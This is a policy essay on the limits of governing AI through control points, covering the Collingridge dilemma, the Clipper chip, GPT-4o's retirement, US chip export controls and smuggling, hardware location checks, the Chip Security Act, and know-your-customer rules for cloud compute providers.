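David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could easily have banned cars but had little idea what harm they would do. By 1960 the harm was obvious, but half the voters lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

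The second half of the problem is technological lock-in, in which a technology stays in use because of everything people have fitted to it, even if they would choose differently starting afresh. Individual users face lock-in as switching costs. For a business that uses AI, these might include rewriting instructions tuned to one model, testing the new model's mistakes, retraining staff and moving stored data. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites research by Engels arguing that customers who can't take their data with them lose bargaining power when a service changes. Wu adds that another model isn't necessarily a real alternative if people can't carry their established ways of working over to it. Many customers can therefore be locked in even in a market with a dozen good vendors.

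Suppose a government requires every vendor that hosts AI models to maintain a tested way of withdrawing a dangerous one. While few people depend on AI, vendors can add this cheaply and a withdrawal would harm hardly anyone. But users who dislike the rule can move to a vendor abroad, because they would lose little by switching. Ten years later, hospitals may be using the same models to schedule operations. Switching would then be hard, so users couldn't easily avoid the rule, but officials may be afraid to withdraw a model because doing so could disrupt patients' care.

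The harm from using a control point depends on how much it shuts off. Suspending a fraud ring's account barely affects the rest of society, however dependent everyone has become, and it hurts the ring more if the ring is dependent too. Withdrawing the whole model cuts off hospitals as well as the fraudsters. As dependence grows, a control that can target one user therefore becomes stronger, while the threat of a general shutdown becomes less believable.

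### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a control on telephone encryption before most people depended on the technology. Telephones were about to get strong encryption, and officials feared losing the ability to listen to criminals. Government engineers had designed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let the government decrypt them. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between the Treasury and a standards agency so that neither could listen alone. With each encrypted call, the chip would send data that let investigators with legal authority find the right key. Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary, but the government was in effect trying to create dependence on the chip by promising to order so many phones that officials expected the market to follow.

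In a March 1994 poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written from the side of the chip's opponents, reports that only two of the 320 comments sent to the standards agency were favourable. A few months after the poll, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the block of data meant to give the government access and still keep the encryption, so the government couldn't listen even if it had the keys. According to the Crypto Museum, only one telephone encryptor ever used the chip.

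The government then turned to export controls, which gave it more leverage. American software companies needed licences to export encryption, and in October 1996 Vice President Gore offered to let them sell stronger encryption abroad if they worked on products with recoverable keys. To develop such products, eleven companies formed an alliance, which grew to more than fifty members. Companies that had ignored a voluntary chip responded when their foreign sales were at stake. But the policy collapsed around the end of 1997, and in 1999 the White House lifted nearly all export limits on retail encryption.

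Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed about a dozen people involved and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. Buyers abroad had little reason to accept a product if Washington could obtain the key. An industry survey in 1993 had already counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. But one interviewee, a former technical director at the National Security Agency, thought court rulings against the export rules were the main cause, and another, the agency's former top lawyer, said nobody had looked very closely at the industry's argument about lost sales.

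The Clipper chip is a good example of how weak a control point is before people depend on it, since people could avoid the chip and did. It is weaker evidence that early controls are cheap, because the chips were expensive and came from a single supplier. Timing was also only part of the problem, because many people didn't want the government to hold their encryption keys and might have objected just as strongly ten years later.

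In 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act to preserve wiretapping as telephone networks went digital. Kehl and colleagues describe a fierce debate that ended in a compromise. Telephone companies had to make their networks tappable, but customers could still use their own encryption, and the companies didn't have to break it. This control probably survived partly because callers already depended on the telephone companies and had nowhere else to go. The act also preserved a power that the police had long had, whereas Clipper depended on people buying a new product with the wiretap built in.

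### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested in large numbers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts that used the protest's hashtag over nine days that month. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as a creative business that had built its work around GPT-4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend. Posts that complained of losing a choice also tended to mention users' rights. Lai considers the removal of choice a key catalyst of the protest, although this kind of study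 can show only a correlation. The posts are good evidence of what upset the protesters, but they came from just 381 accounts and show very little about ChatGPT's other users.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded on 13 February 2026, the date it had announced on 29 January. By then, OpenAI (2026) said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and newer models had gained the warmth and creative help that people had missed. That figure slightly understates demand, because it counts all users when only paying ones had regained access to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another revolt in the days before the retirement, but the company went ahead.

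In the terms of the model, OpenAI had raised V°. Six months gave people time to move, and the replacements had improved, so most of them lost less when GPT-4o was withdrawn. An oversight body could copy this method when a danger develops slowly, but it would not help if somebody were already using a model to attack hospitals.

GPT-4o's withdrawal is only a rough stand-in for a safety shutdown, because OpenAI was replacing its own product and offered a substitute from the first day. The government order to Anthropic in June 2026 is a closer match. But the GPT-4o episode should worry a safety regulator, because OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, so the bond that drove the protest was part of what the company wanted to reduce. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them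 to oppose its retirement. Officials who tried to withdraw a harmful companion model could meet the strongest opposition from the users it affected most.

### What surveys of AI use leave out

Most figures on AI in business measure use, and they vary widely with the question asked. In 2025 the consultancy McKinsey reported that 88 per cent of the organisations in its survey regularly used AI in at least one business function. That summer the US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services at under 10 per cent, but its survey includes many tiny firms and asked only about the previous two weeks. Gallup found in mid-2025 that 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 8 per cent used it daily. Use has grown since then.

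None of these surveys measures what would happen if the service stopped. An employee who uses a chatbot every day to polish emails would barely notice. A warehouse that lets an AI system plan its deliveries could stop shipping within hours, yet it might be counted as one business using AI in one function. The surveys also cover only products, while businesses may depend on the same model underneath them. Two rival delivery companies can buy software from different firms without knowing that both programs call the same hosted model, so one shutdown would stop them both.

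Measuring dependence directly requires finding out how long each user takes to switch, what work goes undone in the meantime, and whether anyone still knows how to do it by hand. Hospitals learn this about electricity by testing their backup generators. A regulator could ask important users of AI to run without their usual model for a day and report what broke. Until somebody does this on a large scale, claims that a society is or isn't too dependent to shut a model down are mostly guesses.

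### Controls with an expiry date

The main argument against early controls is that they freeze rules before anyone understands the risks. Clipper, for example, would have put a secret government algorithm into hardware in 1993, before most people had heard of the web. Strong encryption spread instead, and Kehl and colleagues credit it with making online banking, shopping and medical records possible. A Clipper standard might not have prevented all that, but its designers could hardly have weighed the harm to industries that didn't exist yet. AI changes faster than telephones did, and a rule written around today's hosted chatbots could easily miss the danger and burden something harmless.

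Defenders of early controls can reply that a rule needn't be permanent. Lawmakers can write in an expiry date and require a review of the evidence before any renewal. Collingridge, who put little faith in better forecasts, gave a similar answer to his own dilemma. He wanted decisions that people could easily correct once they turned out to be wrong.

Expiry dates have a mixed history. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress set several new surveillance powers to lapse at the end of 2005, but it repeatedly renewed the best known of them, section 215, before letting it expire in March 2020. Some of those renewals came before most people knew that the government was using the section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A review does little good if the reviewers can't find out how officials have used the power. Expiry can also help whoever holds the power. Under Gore's 1996 offer,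 export licences lasted six months, which pressed companies to make progress on recoverable keys or risk losing their licences.

Growing dependence creates a further difficulty that the reply doesn't really address. If a control lapses by mistake in 2030, lawmakers who want it back in 2032 will face a larger industry and more users with something to lose. They could reduce this risk by letting different parts of the control expire at different times. The technical ability to suspend a service is hard to add later, so the duty to maintain it could run for a long time. The list of dangers that justify using it is the part most likely to be wrong, so it could lapse every year or two. This still leaves a working switch in place between reviews, and a short list of permitted uses won't do much to reassure people who distrust whoever holds it.

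## AI chips: export licences and checks built into hardware

The United States already has a control point for AI chips. Sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to China and many other countries, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Officials have real power over a chip until it ships but very little afterwards, because it keeps working whoever ends up with it. Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips are, and engineers have designed controls that would go much further.

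### How an AI chip gets made

Production starts with a lithography machine, which projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which the machine produces by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. ASML is the only company that makes machines that use this light, and it relies on suppliers that are nearly as hard to replace. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, which is one reason the Dutch company has to heed the US government.

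Nvidia, the largest designer of AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need), owns no factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which took about 71 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix had 57 per cent of the market for this memory in the same quarter, Samsung 22 per cent and Micron 21 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research. These shares explain why Akimitsu gives this market a very high concentration score. TSMC then does most of the packaging that joins processor and memory, and server companies build the result into complete machines.

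Chip design is less concentrated than the steps around it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. TSMC manufactures those designs as well as Nvidia's. A government could restrict AI chips through a handful of companies, but most of them are outside the United States, which makes this harder for Washington.

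### American law in a Taiwanese factory

Countries normally control exports from their own territory, but American export law also covers American-made items wherever they are, and foreign products that contain more than a set proportion of controlled American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, it even covers some foreign products with no American parts, if their makers used controlled American technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology.

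A chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC ships from its factory to Shenzhen can still need an American export licence. TSMC's production line includes machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, three American companies that supply practically every advanced chip factory, so the chip can count as a direct product of American technology. If it does, and the buyer or destination is on the relevant list, TSMC needs a licence from Washington. American officials could not physically stop the chip from leaving the factory, but TSMC complies because it would otherwise risk losing the machines, spare parts and service engineers that keep its factories running, much as a Turkish bank that defies US sanctions risks losing its dollar account.

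The direct product rule dates from 1959, but the United States did not make major use of it until it targeted Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. This hurt Huawei less than officials had hoped, because foreign companies could still supply it with goods that contained few American parts, and TSMC went on making the processors for its phones. In May 2020 the department extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, so in August the department extended the rule to those too. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because the restrictions had pushed it to sell its Honor phone business.

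In October 2022 the department applied the same method to a whole country. A foreign-made chip above a certain performance now needed a licence to go to China, whoever the buyer was. The rules caught chips that passed two thresholds, one for calculating speed and another for how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Nvidia promptly produced the A800, which calculated as fast as its existing A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, safely under the limit of 600. A year later the department dropped the data threshold and relied mainly on a score called total processing performance:

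TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scores roughly 15,800, far over the limit of 4,800. The company's next model for China, the H20, does 148 trillion and scores about 2,400. It also has more memory than the H100, which makes it better at running finished models than its score suggests. Any published threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design a product that falls just under it, and regulators have lagged behind Nvidia's engineers for much of this history.

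### Caps, fees and reversals

The Biden administration tried to cover the rest of the world with its last big chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. The rule let 18 close allies buy chips freely and kept about two dozen adversaries from buying them. Everyone else, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced national caps of very roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. A trusted cloud company could build beyond a country's cap if it accepted security conditions and kept three-quarters of its computing power in the United States and the 18 allies. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

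On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have insulted dozens of friendly countries by ranking them second. Part of the idea has since come back. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The new rule is aimed mainly at the remote use of chips through the cloud. An executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers who had already passed background checks now faced new compliance requirements.

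Policy on China itself has been even less stable. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, and in July it reversed that decision. In August it agreed to issue licences to Nvidia and its rival AMD in return for 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips. Lawyers quickly pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licences. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a 25 per cent share. This time the administration took the money as an import tariff, which it could collect because the chips had to stop in the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

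These terms weaken the claim that the licence requirement exists for security. If a chip is too dangerous to sell, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make it safer. The administration also argued that it was better to keep China dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That strategy is coherent, but it aims to preserve leverage and has little to do with preventing dangerous uses of AI.

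Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the H200 remains available to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling it there. In *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, Nash (2026) mentions documents showing that the Trump administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

### How much gets smuggled

There was already a fair amount of evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* collects several press reports: vendors openly selling banned H100s at a market in Shenzhen, three men charged with fraud in Singapore, and a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China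 in three months. If each chip cost $60,000 with its share of the server, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, then somebody relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. That range is so wide that it shows little more than that smuggling is big enough to matter. Court cases offer firmer evidence about much smaller amounts, but they cover only the smugglers who are caught. In 2025, for example, a Texas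 company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Huang has since softened his position. After members of Congress interviewed him for 11 hours on 1 December 2026, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Two days later Huang told senators much the same in public. He still maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

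Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US authorities are investigating. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Yet Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang explained that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let the inspectors see inside some of the boxes.

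The Commerce Department can require a licence for sales to a named customer simply by sending the exporter an "is informed" letter. Nvidia says it never got one about Megaspeed, although Gioino notes that Commerce investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Farrell and Newman's point about institutions applies here, since Washington had jurisdiction over Nvidia but apparently failed to send the letter.

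### What the controls have done to Chinese supply

China can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so its largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses an older kind and exposes each layer several times to get finer lines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a SMIC processor made this way, which many people in Washington had thought was years away. But the method is slow and wastes more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated from Huawei's published plans that the computing power of its output would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and only about 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

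Huawei also got some of its supply from TSMC, which was not supposed to make chips for it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's AI chips after front companies placed the orders. China's total supply therefore depends on stockpiles and evasion as well as domestic factories, and outsiders can estimate only the factories' output with much confidence.

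The controls have probably slowed China's AI companies. The founder of DeepSeek, one of the best known, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But the controls also gave Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Transformer cites reports that China planned to triple its AI chip production in 2026. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 once Washington allowed its sale again, and told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. China had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022, so it would surely have built some of this industry anyway. In terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, both governments are now reducing China's dependence on Nvidia, and therefore the power Washington gets from refusing a licence.

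### Identity and attestation

A control inside the chip could keep working after the sale. Every such control depends on verifying the chip's identity. During manufacture, the chipmaker places a secret number, called a private key, in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector's computer later sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. A recording of an earlier answer would fail because the random number is different every time.

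In attestation, the chip uses the same key to sign the random number along with a fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. The inspector can then compare the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Nvidia has built both features into its data-centre chips since the H100, and cloud customers use them to check that a rented machine hasn't been tampered with.

Neither reveals what the chip is working on. A chip helping to design a weapon would send the same fingerprint as one sorting holiday photographs if they ran the same firmware. Researchers have proposed ways for chips to report on the work itself, such as the size of a training run, but these require much more new technology.

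### Working out where a chip is

To check a chip's location, the inspector also times how long the chip takes to return its signed answer to a server at a known place, called a landmark. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer comes back in 6 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,800 km there and back, so the chip is within 900 km of the server.

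The chip is probably much closer than that, because light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and routers add delays. A careful inspector still uses the vacuum speed, because the result then holds whatever equipment the chip's owner has installed.

Showing that a chip is within 900 km of a landmark is enough to rule out China in some places but not others. It is enough in Kuala Lumpur, since the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. It is not enough in Hanoi, because Shenzhen is less than 900 km away. The Chinese border is only about 130 km from Hanoi, so a landmark there would need an answer within 0.9 milliseconds. Over ordinary fibre, only a chip within about 90 km could answer that quickly, even with no routers in between. Good checks near a border therefore need a landmark very close to the data centre.

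A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark server but can't speed it up, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. But a chip that is in Kuala Lumpur might take 40 milliseconds to reply over a congested network, which is consistent with any location within 6,000 km, including Beijing. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near the landmark, but not that it is far away. A slow or missing reply gives officials a reason to send someone to look.

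Transformer, drawing on work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the necessary firmware update would cost perhaps less than a million dollars. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, which is far less than the $1 billion worth of chips smuggled in three months. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary rented cloud servers. However, the method assumes that a chip's private key never leaves the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in commercial attestation systems, particularly when an attacker has physical access to the hardware.

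Nvidia now has its own version, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the software to monitor the health of their chips, and it also verifies the chips' identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it combines data from the servers with communication delays. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview with Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, out of the millions Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about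 20 miles at best. Even that accuracy requires careful timing, because a 20-mile error changes a signal's round trip by only a fifth of a millisecond.

### Licences that run out

A location check reveals that a chip has gone missing, but an expiring usage licence would stop people from using it. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, described a firmware version in 2024, and researchers at RAND proposed a similar scheme the same year. The chip would count how much work it had done. When it reached the limit, it would slow down or stop until its owner supplied a new licence, signed by the regulator or the chipmaker and valid only for that chip. The owner could deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

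A licence check built into a chip requires a counter that survives a power cut, firmware that the owner can't replace with an older version, and an issuer whose signing key stays safe. Chips with their own identity and the ability to reject unsigned firmware already exist. Nvidia also sells software that divides a chip among several users and deliberately runs slowly without a valid licence. But nobody has applied this kind of licensing to export control, and the designs for doing so remain proposals.

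Expiring licences would shift power from chip users to the licence issuer far more than location checks would. If Washington stops selling chips to a country today, the country keeps the ones it has, and they may run for years. If those chips needed a new licence every 90 days, the country could lose the use of all of them within three months, so it would depend heavily on the issuer's goodwill. A regulator could use that power to shut down a rogue data centre, and a president could use it as leverage in a trade dispute.

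The most ambitious proposal, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", is meant to address that problem in the hardware. Petrie and several colleagues described it in 2025. A separate security processor would sit beside the accelerator in an enclosure that erases its secrets if anyone forces it open. The processor would inspect the instructions and data going past and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of unapproved training runs. Several governments could share control of the rules, so that none could change them alone.

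Rivals who don't trust each other could in principle use such chips to keep a treaty, since each could inspect the design and neither could change the rules alone. This approach is also the furthest from being ready, because it needs new hardware, and major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two or three years. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a determined government with a laboratory and plenty of time. The approach would not cover chips already in use.

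### The Chip Security Act

Congress has considered much more modest requirements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May, would have required exported AI chips to carry location verification within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have had to report credible signs that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill's sponsors presented it partly as a way to loosen controls, arguing that better detection of smuggling would let friendly countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork.

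The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, and it can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the list of permitted methods includes periodic on-site audits, that one method is enough, and that the department chooses which. The department could therefore satisfy the law with audits alone and not require location checks.

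Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal background, points out that the bill calls those audits periodic but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler who knows the date could borrow the missing chips back for the audit. The requirement also covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the law passes, which rules out waiting for new hardware. It applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves companies plenty of room to argue that something isn't practicable.

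The duty is only to find out whether a chip has been diverted, and it does not require a kill switch to turn the chip off. Transformer made the same observation about the original bill. In mid-2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a chip-security amendment to the annual defence bill with the same narrow purpose. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have the department begin assessing possible verification methods on the day of enactment, in consultation with the public. The programme would cost the government little, about $12 million up to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

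The act now looks likely to become law as part of that defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, accepted the act on 3 December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act but had not released the bill's final text, so the act's deadlines and permitted methods could still change.

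The same agreement covers two tougher measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with US controls, and would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government had denounced the plan to add the three measures when it emerged in July.

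### Back doors and trust

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. The timing also suited Beijing, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, because Washington had just allowed H20 sales again. But the worry was reasonable, since a foreign government was openly discussing adding tracking to hardware that China's data centres relied on.

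Nvidia replied within days that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that they never should. Its chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip and argued that a secret way into a chip is a single point of failure that criminals and hostile governments will eventually find. He added that security engineers have spent decades learning to avoid such weaknesses.

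That argument is strong against a kill switch and much weaker against a location check. The check uses an identity key that the chip already has and a signature that customers already ask for. It doesn't expose the data the chip is processing, and an outsider who abused it would learn only roughly where the chip was. Transformer suggests that Nvidia treated the two ideas as the same problem because both could make foreign customers trust it less. Nvidia signs the chips' firmware updates and Washington can put pressure on Nvidia, so a customer in Jakarta might reasonably ask what the next update will do. That risk already exists without the act, though a legal duty to install tracking would make it harder to ignore.

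The chip industry's objections were more practical. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and another trade body, TechNet, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were burdensome and might not work, and asked for a full review of their technical feasibility before any law. Six months was a short deadline, and the later draft doubled it. Later reports weakened the claim that tracking might be infeasible. In November 2026 Newsroom America relayed a report in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the bill's requirements were technically doable. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would impose tracking on some of its own customers.

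The objection that tracked chips will drive buyers to Huawei is harder to answer. Washington wants the world to build on American hardware, and a country that suspects its chips are sending information to a foreign power has a reason to look elsewhere. Huawei can't yet make enough chips to supply China, let alone other countries, so few buyers could switch soon. They could in time, and they would have a much stronger reason to if the location check were later expanded into an expiring licence.

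Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised a more basic doubt in 2025, as the administration was loosening its controls. He told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about keeping chips from China, and that this might not be true for much longer. The votes in Congress suggest that many lawmakers still care a great deal. But the Commerce Department, which never sent Nvidia a letter about Megaspeed, would choose the method for checking location and follow up on the missing chips.

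## Identity checks on cloud customers and AI agents

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can often rent them from a data centre in another country. Until November 2026, most lawyers thought this was legal under American export rules. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would increase its advanced computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026.

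Renting chips out has one oversight advantage over exporting them, because a cloud company can switch off a rented chip the same day, while an exporter can't take back one it has shipped. For this reason Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They wanted the US government to require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must identify theirs.

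### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can learn a good deal about its customers without reading their data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers already collect and how easily a customer could fake it. Names, addresses and payment details are fairly easy to fake, but the number of chips a customer rents, and for how many hours, is almost impossible to fake because the provider allocates the chips and bills for them. Providers also measure electricity use and the traffic between machines to keep their data centres working, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise these patterns, but doing so would probably slow the job down.

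These measurements are often enough to guess what kind of job is running. A large training run in 2024 would have kept tens of thousands of chips busy almost constantly, exchanging data in regular patterns and sending very little to the outside world. A model that answers the public's questions has to exchange data with the internet all day. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, but the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

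Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider screens 10,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that somebody should have reported. Software with that accuracy would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms. The provider would then have to question hundreds of innocent customers about confidential work, so a measurement like this is a better reason to question a customer than to suspend one.

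A cloud provider can check customers' identities, keep records for investigators and report customers to the government. It can refuse to give a developer access to its chips until the developer proves that it has notified officials of a large training run, and it can slow a suspicious job or suspend the account. It can't easily stop one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because it would have to look inside the account to tell the models apart.

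Some providers would be checking themselves or a close business partner. Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to AI developers they have invested in, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to in-house computing. This would stop companies from avoiding the duties by using their own data centres, but they would still have a conflict of interest.

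### Copying the banks

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a customer seeking enough computing power to train a leading model would have to prove that it was a registered company, name its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it), and describe in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would report warning signs to the government, such as money with no clear source or a request for far more computing power than today's best models need.

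The banks' record is mixed. American regulators barely enforced the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led other banks to report much more. At the same time, customers became more evasive. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

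Egan and Heim expected a computing scheme to be much cheaper, since only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. That was probably right in 2023, although they also expected the number to grow. They were too hopeful about shell companies. They thought a new federal rule, which would soon require American companies to disclose their beneficial owners, would help providers identify who was behind them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from the rule.

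### Counting operations

In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A cloud company can estimate the total from its own bills:

Operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves in practice. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer rents 40,000 of them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 34 per cent utilisation, the total is

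40,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶

which is just over the threshold. Heim and colleagues thought it would take around 60,000 H100s for the same period at the same utilisation, but that many would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer needs over a third fewer chips than they said.

At $2 per chip per hour, this run would cost about $170 million. Egan and Heim point out that buyers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider has plenty of time to ask who the customer is.

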